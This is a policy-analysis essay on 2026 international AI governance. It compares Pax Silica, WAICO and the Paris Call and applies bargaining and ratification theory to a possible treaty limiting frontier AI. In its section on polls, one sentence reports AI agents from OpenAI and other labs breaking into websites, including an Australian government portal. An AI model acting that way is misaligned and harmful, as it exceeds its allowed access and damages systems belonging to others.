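Organisers often approach their friends first because friends are the most likely to agree. But an early coalition of friends can deter the rival whose agreement matters most. The November declaration came four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. Starting with China would also be risky, because allies might suspect a deal at their expense. Using Sebenius's method to decide whom to approach first would require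 evidence on whether Japan or Britain would follow Washington into an agreement it had already made with Beijing. The Gulf War is a weak guide because Bush needed partners for one short campaign, whereas a limit on AI would need them for decades.

### Three groupings of 2026

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organisation | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China | France |
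| Members | About two dozen; ten signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November | 29 signatories on 16 July; 38 by early November | Six states and ten companies on 9 November |
| Purpose | To secure the supplies and infrastructure behind AI | To widen access to civilian AI and cooperate on its governance | To test frontier models, report incidents and clarify who is responsible |
| Obligations | Political promises; five proposed working groups | A founding treaty without clear commitments on AI | Voluntary commitments without a timetable or penalties |
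| Who is missing | China and Russia | The United States, the rest of the G7 and all EU states | The United States, China, Britain and Japan; Google and Meta |

Pax Silica deals with minerals, energy, chips and other things AI developers need. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of June, including the EU, while the Brookings briefing counts 24 signatories. The National's list does not include Taiwan, despite its importance to the chip supply. That month, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, introduced a declaration on the opportunities of AI that 35 countries signed, and said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction".

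The San Francisco Declaration goes further on security. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed it, according to the State Department release reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They called protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure a shared task and reaffirmed that they would cooperate on enforcing "our respective policies", wording that lets each government keep its own export rules. According to A News, Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, but no announcement of their signatures appears to have followed by early December.

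WAICO is a formal international organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's aims. The Business Times' opinion piece *Waico* notes that no state from the G7 or the EU has joined.

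China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's text of the decision, and China was the first state to ratify. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as both the agreement's starting date and the date of the Russian government's decree accepting it, so the site may have confused the two.

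President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, many of them by video, for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Taking part was not the same as signing. ABC Color reported that the participants included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The EU had no official representative, according to Al Bayan.

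| Took part in Paris | States |
|---|---|
| Signed | France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Did not sign | Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United States |

Ten companies also signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore accepted commitments that their own government did not. The companies promised to let qualified independent experts test their advanced models, publish known risks and install ways to interrupt a model's operation. The governments promised to clarify liability for large-scale harm and to protect whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluation and to publish non-sensitive results.

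The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so a company could report that its model was dangerous and still release it. But if the tests do take place, other governments will learn something about American models without needing the United States to sign.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions the Norwegian–Finnish call among the efforts it builds on. More than 20 leaders had endorsed that call in September, while six states signed in Paris. Endorsing an appeal for future rules may be easier than promising to act oneself. But the Paris meeting was small and the text is still open to new signatories, so the drop is not a fair measure of lost support.

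### Interests that cut across the blocs

Governments' goals for AI divide less neatly than the memberships, which suggest an American bloc, a Chinese bloc and a few European states between them.

Developing countries in both camps want access to AI. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that in the Global Digital Compact talks, some developing countries suspected that safety rules would deny them the technology, like another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Western governments and campaigners had treated AI mainly as a human rights question, while many poorer states wanted to discuss its use in development.

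Pakistan gave access to AI as a reason for joining WAICO. Its foreign ministry said it would work to narrow the gap between countries in AI and promote fairer access (Ijaz 2026, *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member*). But Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines joined Pax Silica, so a wish for technology or investment can lead a state into either camp. Because China and the United States now both offer such benefits, that wish can also lead a state away from a safety agreement that offers none.

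Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. Its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and The National lists the country in Pax Silica. The Kazakh government said it was joining WAICO to exchange good practice, build its abilities and reduce the technological gap, according to the legal news site Zakon.kz. These aims do not rule out an American partnership, and Kazakhstan has minerals that Pax Silica's members want. It has also tried for decades to stay on good terms with Russia, China and the West at once. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did at least ten other Pax Silica members, so its absence does not show that it had to choose between the two groupings.

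Middle powers without a frontier developer would suffer from a dangerous model but earn little from building one, which gives them good reason to want limits. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands are in both Pax Silica and the Paris Call. The two are compatible because a country can want both reliable chip supplies and independent tests of the models that run on those chips. President Alexander Stubb of Finland welcomed company leaders' presence in Paris, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). He did not present his country's signature as a choice against Washington.

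Britain and Japan are also in Pax Silica but did not sign in Paris. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, Libnanews reported. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan supported closer cooperation on testing but added that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her remark suggests an objection to a common framework, though neither leader fully explained not signing. Both countries have AI security institutes, which can work with others on tests without the Paris text.

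Chip suppliers worry about losing customers. The Netherlands and France oppose the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict ASML's sale and servicing of chip-making machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe, so if the Dutch government joins an export ban, the company loses sales that it cannot replace there. The Dutch government can therefore belong to an American supply-chain coalition and still resist the American policy that matters most to its largest technology company. ASML is also the largest shareholder in Mistral, with about 11%, which gives it an interest in European AI developers as well as Chinese customers.

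These divisions make rigid blocs less likely, because a state with interests on both sides has a reason to look for compromises. They also make it harder to use chips to pressure states outside an AI agreement, as several proposals for such an agreement would do.

### Whether to start small

A coalition can begin with a few enthusiastic states or try to include everyone from the start. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that cooperation goes deeper if states join in order of willingness. The keenest states set a demanding standard, and the others join once they are ready to accept it. If all the states write the rules together, the reluctant ones lower the standard, and it may stay low.

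A hypothetical example shows how the order in which states join can affect who joins. Five states want a limit on AI training, with preferred strictness levels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Each will accept a limit up to 0.25 stricter than it prefers in exchange for the other benefits of membership. If all five decide by majority vote, they choose 0.6, which every state except the last will accept. If the first two start alone at 0.8, the third can join them but the fourth and fifth cannot.

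Now suppose the fourth state sees the agreement work and raises its preferred level to 0.55. It can then join at 0.8 as well. The two moderate members might like to weaken the limit, but they have only two of the four votes. The agreement therefore has four members at 0.8 instead of four at 0.6. A fifth member with moderate views would give the moderates a majority, so the founders also need a rule that makes the limit hard to weaken.

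The European Union grew in roughly this way. Six countries founded its predecessors in the 1950s, and those that joined later had to accept the existing laws, though some obtained exceptions. The early members gained from free trade among themselves even while others stayed out, but members of a small AI agreement would gain much less if the most capable developers were outside it.

Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) shows that states must choose between wide membership and deep cooperation only if all members have to adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can accept a light one without changing anyone else's. In the example, each of the five states could adopt the limit it prefers, and the others would give up nothing by admitting the last one.

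The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, supports Gilligan's argument. It gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to comply. Even so, China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for poorer members' costs. The treaty now covers every UN member, and the parties have tightened its controls several times. The comparison with frontier AI is limited, however, because manufacturers had found affordable substitutes for many of the chemicals, and frontier AI has no substitute.

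Giving states different duties also works better for some problems than for others. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so deep cuts in one country partly make up for shallow cuts in another. With frontier AI, a single dangerous model might do most of the damage, and strict rules in Norway would not make up for lax ones in California. Gilligan's argument is therefore strongest for the many states that do not host frontier developers. They could join with light duties, such as reporting incidents and refusing to host secret training runs, at little risk to anyone, but light duties for the United States and China would defeat the agreement's purpose.

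The argument by Downs and his colleagues for starting with the most willing states has a related problem in frontier AI, because the states most willing to accept limits have very little AI development to limit. An agreement among all countries except the United States and China would directly cover only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Starting with willing states makes more sense for testing standards and incident reports, which are useful to a small group even if the leading AI states stay out.

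### Charging outsiders

Willing states could also give the leaders a reason to join by making it expensive to stay out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this in *Climate Clubs* (2015) to discourage countries from free-riding on others' emissions cuts. Members of the club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. An outsider would still benefit from the better climate but would have to pay to sell in the club's markets.

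Nordhaus modelled the choices of 15 regions of the world, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club lasted. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly all the regions, but at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in all of them. The threat of tariffs is credible in the model because members gain slightly from imposing them and outsiders do not retaliate.

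The second assumption looks optimistic when the outsiders include the world's two largest economies. Nobody has tried the full scheme. The G7 founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no penalty tariff.

Nordhaus's results suggest that a tariff would do little to get countries to join a demanding AI agreement. Suppose a country's exports to the club are worth 10% of its national income. A 5% tariff on them would cost it at most about 0.5% of that income a year, even if its exporters absorbed the whole charge. The country would join if the agreement's rules cost it 0.2% of national income, but not if they cost 2%. Publishing test results would probably cost less than the tariff. The United States could lose far more from a cap on frontier training, especially if its government believes that AI leadership will decide future wars.

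Refusing to sell chips to outsiders would put more pressure on them than a tariff, because it would reduce what they could gain by continuing AI development. It would work best against states that cannot make advanced chips, and it would need the support of suppliers such as the Netherlands, which already object to losing Chinese orders. The Montreal Protocol paired its lighter duties with a similar measure, restricting trade in the controlled chemicals between its parties and countries that stayed outside.

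### Membership designs for a frontier agreement

Several published proposals specify who should join an AI agreement and in what order. They disagree most about whether the United States and China must join at the start.

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and put large groups of AI chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. The United States and China would lead the founding coalition. Other states could keep using existing AI, and those that stayed out would lose access to chips. Members could also act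 against a dangerous project outside the treaty, with measures ranging from sanctions to disabling its equipment.

This design selects states for capability before willingness, reversing the order that Downs and his colleagues recommend. It would cover most of the relevant computing power on the first day. The main objection is that the two essential members do not want it, and Trump has said plainly that he will not slow down. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but they want a worked-out text ready in case that changes, for instance after a serious accident. That is a reasonable purpose for a draft, but it gives other governments little to do in the meantime.

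*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that could start without the United States and China. Countries that cannot win the race would ban dangerous development at home, monitor each other and restrict trade in AI-related goods with outsiders. Each new member would add to the pressure on those still outside, until the two superpowers found it better to join. The founders would need to include some chip suppliers, because a coalition without them would have little to withhold from outsiders.

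Washington or Beijing could break the chain before it grew. The United States could threaten the Netherlands with tariffs, or remind South Korea that it depends on American defence, and each government would have to decide alone whether to stay. To reduce this risk, the proposal would begin with measures that provoke little retaliation and apply stronger ones only when the coalition is large enough to bear the consequences. This might work for a while, but mild early measures also put little pressure on the leaders in AI, who are moving quickly. The memberships of 2026 are also discouraging, since Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are all in Pax Silica, and of the three only the Netherlands signed the Paris Call.

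*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), comes closest to Nordhaus's club. It proposes an international organisation that would certify whole countries based on how well they regulate AI. Certified countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips. No particular state has to be a founder, but enough large markets must join for exclusion to hurt the countries left out.

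Sceptics can object that customs officers cannot tell whether someone used an uncertified model to design a car or write a program. Certifying countries instead of products partly deals with this, because officers then need to know only where the goods came from. Aviation regulators already judge whole countries in a similar way when they decide whether to admit their airlines. Country certification is a less convincing answer for software sold online, which does not pass through customs. It also leaves poorer states with the fear that Dwan described, unless the certifiers help them qualify and give them different duties from countries with frontier developers.

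## How domestic audiences widen or narrow what governments can sign

Each of these designs depends on governments being able to get it accepted at home. A cabinet may want a limit on AI training that its legislature would reject, and a president may have promised voters never to agree to one. Because the bargaining range is defined as if each state were a single actor, it can include deals that no government could deliver.

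### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a game on two levels, in which governments bargain over a tentative text and each side's constituents then decide whether to ratify it. Ratification here includes any consent the deal needs in practice, whether a senate's vote or the cooperation of a ministry or trade union. All sides must ratify the same text, so constituents can only accept or reject it, and any amendment reopens the talks. A government's win-set is the set of deals its constituents would ratify, and an agreement must fall within every party's win-set.

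A small win-set strengthens a negotiator but also makes failure more likely. In the earlier example of a notice period for new models, state A accepts up to 30 days and state B at least 14. If they split the difference, they settle on 22. Now suppose A's legislature will ratify nothing above 20 days. Splitting the difference then gives 17, a better deal for A. If the legislature refuses anything above 12 days, no deal is possible, because B requires at least 14.

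During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, American negotiators told Panama several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The Senate approved both canal treaties in 1978 with 68 votes, so the warning was probably honest.

Small win-sets also lead to what Putnam calls involuntary defection, when a government makes a promise in good faith and cannot carry it out. In the mid-1980s, German officials were reluctant to coordinate economic policy with the Reagan administration because they doubted that it could cut the budget deficit, however sincere the president was. A partner in AI talks might have the same doubt about an American promise that depends on Congress.

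Division at home does not always make agreement harder. Suppose a country could sign a testing deal or a chip deal with a rival, and needs a majority for either. If 90% of its voters want the testing deal and would rather have nothing than the chip deal, only the testing deal can pass. Suppose instead that 45% want only the testing deal, 45% want only the chip deal, and the remaining 10% prefer the chip deal but would take either over nothing. Both deals now have 55% support, and the negotiator has two options to offer instead of one. (The percentages are Putnam's.)

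Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan to aim for 7% growth, and the United States to free its oil prices. In each country, a faction already wanted what the other governments were demanding but was too weak to get it alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted a stimulus that he privately favoured, and "let himself be pushed". Putnam concludes that neither foreign pressure nor domestic support would have been enough on its own, though he concedes this is hard to prove.

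A safety agency that wants mandatory tests of frontier models could gain in the same way from a foreign partner that demands such tests in return for market access. This requires a domestic faction that already supports the measure. Where nearly everyone opposes it, foreign pressure is more likely to unite them against it.

Putnam also expects self-sufficient countries to have small win-sets, because most of their citizens lose little if talks fail. He therefore expects these countries to sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they do sign. He had the United States in mind, and its lead in AI strengthens the prediction. A country that rents its computing power from abroad has more to lose if talks fail.

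### When many states have to ratify

Each additional state adds another domestic decision on whether to ratify. If each state ratifies with probability 0.9, and the decisions are independent, the probability that all of them ratify is 0.9², or 0.81, for two states and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for ten.

States' ratification decisions are linked. A frightening accident or calmer relations between the great powers would make ratification easier in many capitals at once, and legislators watch what other legislatures do. If states tend to ratify or refuse together, multiplying their individual chances underestimates the chance that all of them ratify. Suppose that half the time conditions are good and every state ratifies, while the other half each state independently has only an 80% chance. Each state still ratifies 90% of the time overall, but the chance that ten states all ratify rises to 55%.

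| States that must all ratify | Independent decisions | Good or bad conditions shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 44 | 1% | 50% |

The error can also be in the opposite direction. If ratification binds each state at once, others may decide to free-ride, in which case each ratification makes the next less likely. A rule that binds no state until all have ratified removes that temptation, but it gives each state a reason to wait for the others, which may lower every state's chance of ratifying below the 90% assumed here.

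The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 and enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The drafters chose states that had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. India objected to being on the list because it did not intend to sign and expected the others to pressure it. India blocked the text in the Geneva disarmament conference, which works by consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

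Ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been much harder. In 1999 the US Senate voted 48 to 51 on the treaty, 19 votes short of the two thirds it needed. China has signed but not ratified, and many observers think it is waiting for the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. By 2025, 178 states had ratified, including only 35 of the 44 that must do so before the treaty can enter into force. The other six holdouts are Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and the treaty is still not in force.

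States' dependence on one another has done more harm than good here, because the most important states have followed each other in refusing. The treaty has still been of some use. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear test explosion.

An AI treaty could use a looser rule for entry into force. If each of ten states ratified independently with a probability of 0.9, a treaty that needed any eight of them would enter into force 93% of the time, compared with 35% for one that needed all ten. But a limit on frontier training makes little sense without the United States and China. A treaty that required both of them and any six of the other eight would enter into force 78% of the time, which is still much better than requiring all ten.

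Adding parties can also make a treaty easier to accept at home. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate agreement that did not also impose commitments on developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol, which lacked such commitments, but he never sent it to the Senate. American senators might likewise reject a limit on AI that bound only the United States and its allies, but consider one that also bound China. The arithmetic above omits this effect because it keeps the 0.9 fixed however many states join.

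### What a public promise costs

Governments also narrow their own win-sets by making promises in public. In 1994 Fearon proposed that a leader who publicly threatens another state and then backs down faces a political penalty at home, known as an audience cost. In his theory, risking this penalty shows opponents that the threat is serious, but it can also lock the leader in by making a fight preferable to retreat. If both leaders are locked in before either learns how determined the other is, they may fight over something that neither thought worth a war at the start.

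*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) tested for these costs in a survey experiment. About 1,100 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied details such as the invader's motive and form of government. Some respondents then read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the main difference was the empty threat.

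Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 33% of those who read that he had stayed out from the beginning. The 16-point difference is Tomz's estimate of the audience cost. The cost was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, for instance by sending troops.

Because respondents were randomly assigned, the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of people in each group. But as Kertzer and Brutger later pointed out, some respondents may have disliked the threat itself rather than the failure to carry it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, also object that Tomz did not compare disapproval of backing down with disapproval of going to war. If voters dislike the war more, a president loses more support by fighting than by backing down, so the threat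 is not credible.

The broadest objection comes from *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), which found hardly any crises since 1945 in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders usually avoid clear commitments. They warn of grave consequences without saying what or when, and if they have to retreat, they can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they meant. Voters also care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. The paper found no case in which a public that wanted peace punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

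The experiment and the historical record are compatible. Tomz measured how people react when a leader clearly breaks a promise, while Snyder and Borghard found that real leaders seldom do so. Audience costs could also be rare in the record because leaders avoid threats they would be punished for dropping. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders avoid empty threats mainly because such threats are bad policy.

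All this research concerns military threats, whereas most commitments on AI are promises to do or not do something. Scholars have extended the idea to broken international agreements, but survey tests have given mixed results, according to Bearce and Cook (2015). In one test, Chaudoin (2014) found that respondents with firm views on trade protection hardly cared whether such protection broke an agreement. Voters who already want faster AI development would probably forgive a government that broke an agreed limit to get it.

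Public promises become more dangerous when both sides make them. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoglu and Tarar, 2005) shows that both negotiators can then end up worse off than if neither had made a promise. For example, if two governments are dividing benefits worth 100 and each promises its public at least 60, they cannot both keep their promises.

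| | B stays silent | B promises 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 50 each | A 40, B 60 |
| A promises 60 | A 60, B 40 | 42 each |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments are dividing 100 points, and each can promise its public that it will get 60. If neither promises, they get 50 each. If only one promises, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both promise, they settle for 50 each, and each loses 8 at home for breaking its promise, which leaves it with 42. Each government does better by promising, whatever the other does, so both promise and end up with less than if neither had. If each stood to lose more than 50 points by breaking its promise, neither would accept an even split, and the talks would deadlock. Leventoglu and Tarar see this as a reason to negotiate in secret.

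Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, adding "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had taken the opposite position in September, saying that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. One of the two governments would have to publicly back down before a UN body could limit frontier AI development.

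Trump's promise against "globalist regulation" of AI makes a global limit harder to sign, but it does little to stop a bilateral one with Xi. He did not define "globalist", so he could describe an agreement with Xi as an arrangement between two great powers, which is the sort of loophole that Snyder and Borghard describe. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also records him saying in the speech that AI had "some bad elements" that required care, which gave him a reason to sign something. By the next day he was telling reporters about "joint guardrails" with China.

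### Audiences in one-party states

Fearon expected democracies to benefit most from audience costs, because voters can remove their leaders. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) adds that the theory depends on a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether its leader's foreign policy has succeeded.

Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that other people can punish an autocrat. In many one-party and military regimes, senior officials can combine to remove a leader who has embarrassed the country. Three conditions have to hold:

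- The officials are able to act together against the leader.
- They think backing down is worse than never having made the threat.
- Foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk.

Weeks tested this on disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force, and looked at whether the target responded in kind. Targets resisted threats from one-party states about as often as threats from democracies, but resisted threats from personal dictatorships more often. This fits her argument, since a dictator who controls the careers of everyone around him has little to fear from them.

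It is unclear how much Xi's colleagues can constrain him. China is a one-party state, but Xi has removed the presidential term limit and filled the leadership with allies. If his colleagues cannot punish him, he can change course on AI more easily than an American president can, which also makes his promises less credible.

Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) studied nationalist crowds as a domestic audience in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*. A protest against a foreign country can turn against the Chinese government, and it becomes harder to stop as it grows. Allowing one therefore shows that Beijing would find concessions hard to make, while preventing one shows that it wants a settlement. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the authorities let students demonstrate. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an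 American spy plane, they kept students off the streets, and the two governments settled the dispute in under two weeks.

Foreign governments can misread these signals. Snyder and Borghard doubt that autocrats understand democratic audience costs as the theory requires, and American officials may be no better at judging what Xi can concede. Street protests are also a poor guide to public opposition on AI, because few people would march about a training limit. Chinese nationalists would be more likely to object online, where censors can let complaints spread or delete them, and outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened.

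### Who has to accept an AI deal

**United States.** The incident channel with China needed no vote in Congress. A limit on training would have to bind private companies, so it would probably need legislation even if the president did not call it a treaty. Without Congress, the president can therefore deliver a lot on information sharing but very little on limits.

Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while others want more limited rules. A 2025 bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers put advanced systems through federal tests before release. American politics around China could block an AI deal that would otherwise have enough support. Before the September summit, members of both parties pressed Trump to confront Xi over reports that China had given Iran intelligence for attacks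 on American troops, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

AI developers are divided. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down, although two leading ones had warned about the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Paris Call. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backs Leading the Future, a political fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group on the other side. Washington's negotiators would thus find companies both for and against a testing agreement, the kind of division that gave governments room to make a deal in Bonn.

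Employees can refuse to cooperate. In 2018 several thousand Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which analysed drone video for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract lapse. But their influence has limits. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Staff who support an international agreement could help it last by reporting violations, but opponents could move to a country that hasn't joined.

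In China, the party leadership decides and the legislature approves its decisions. Xi has personally backed international rules for AI. At the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, he promoted a world AI organisation and called for AI to be a "public good for the international community" (Newsmax, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade*, 2025). Abandoning that position would be awkward for him, but it is broad enough to fit almost any agreement.

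Chinese companies want advanced chips and the freedom to catch up. An agreement that froze both countries at their present levels would leave Chinese companies behind, and nationalists could describe it as American containment. Before the September summit, state media and other commentators told readers that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). That has made such an agreement harder to explain, because readers who believe China is about to win will see little reason to accept a limit.

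In the European Union, companies complain that rules hold them back, while campaigners and many members of the European Parliament want the AI Act enforced in full. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years. The Act can help EU negotiators, because a treaty that requires no more than existing EU law adds little to European companies' costs and puts their foreign competitors under the same duties.

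Ratification may be slower when a treaty covers matters that belong partly to national governments, because all 27 EU members then have to ratify it under their own procedures. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, delayed the signing of the EU-Canada trade agreement by two weeks. The EU's signature can therefore depend on far more than one domestic decision, which is not accounted for in the calculation based on ten states.

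India's government can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament, though it may need new laws to carry it out. Politically it has less freedom. In 2008 left-wing parties withdrew their support from Manmohan Singh's government over a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, which they said would compromise India's independence. The government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. Indian politicians also remember the non-proliferation treaty as an attempt to deny the country technology. A limit on AI that left the American and Chinese leads in place would revive that complaint. There is also worry about jobs in the country's large software industry, and the government has promised voters that AI will bring development. An agreement that gave India computing power and a share in writing the rules would be much easier to defend in Delhi than one about safety alone.

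### What the polls measure

Polls suggest that the American public would accept more regulation than its government offers. Gallup, NBC News and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, have asked Americans about AI since 2025. YouGov asked a similar question in Britain for the campaign group ControlAI, and the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries. The paraphrased questions below show the choices respondents were given.

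| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% rules; 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
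| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or the reverse? | 57% risks; 34% benefits |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% yes |
| Pew, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | 89% yes in India; 44% in the United States |

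The wording of poll questions matters a great deal. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superhuman AI after enough testing, and a treaty could satisfy one group and disappoint the other. Gallup told respondents that safety rules might slow development, which makes its 80% more convincing than the result of a question about whether safety is good. But Gallup did not mention that China might carry on. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans evidently want both safety rules and a lead, and a negotiator may have to give up part of one to get the other.

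In a poll closer to Putnam's idea of ratification, respondents would choose between no agreement and a particular one, described with its members and how inspectors would check compliance. Pollsters could randomly vary whether China had signed. None of the five polls does this, so they show the direction of opinion but reveal little about the size of any government's win-set.

Even a large majority in favor of a training limit may have little influence. Putnam expects the groups most affected by an agreement to have the most say in ratifying it, and a training limit would impose its costs on a few rich companies while spreading its benefits over everyone. Hürriyet Daily News described OpenAI agents breaking into websites, including an Australian government portal, and similar incidents at other laboratories. Such events may lead more people to see AI as an immediate danger and vote on that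 basis, which could give the majority more influence.

There is little comparable evidence from China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in countries like China are more urban and educated than the general population. The question was also about products and services, and people who like those may still want limits on superintelligence. Pollsters would find it difficult to ask directly about a limit the Communist Party had not yet endorsed, and respondents might not answer freely.

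### One dialogue under two names

The channel and dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 show how two governments can present one deal to different publics. Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The Korea Times reported that he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The list of results from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead.

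Trump wrote that Xi had "seemed to like" the new term, "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said it respected the American side's choice and the two sides could seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days later Guo was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". That is close to what China announced in May, when Guo said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

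The two accounts also differ in substance.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and also to prevent misuse together |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
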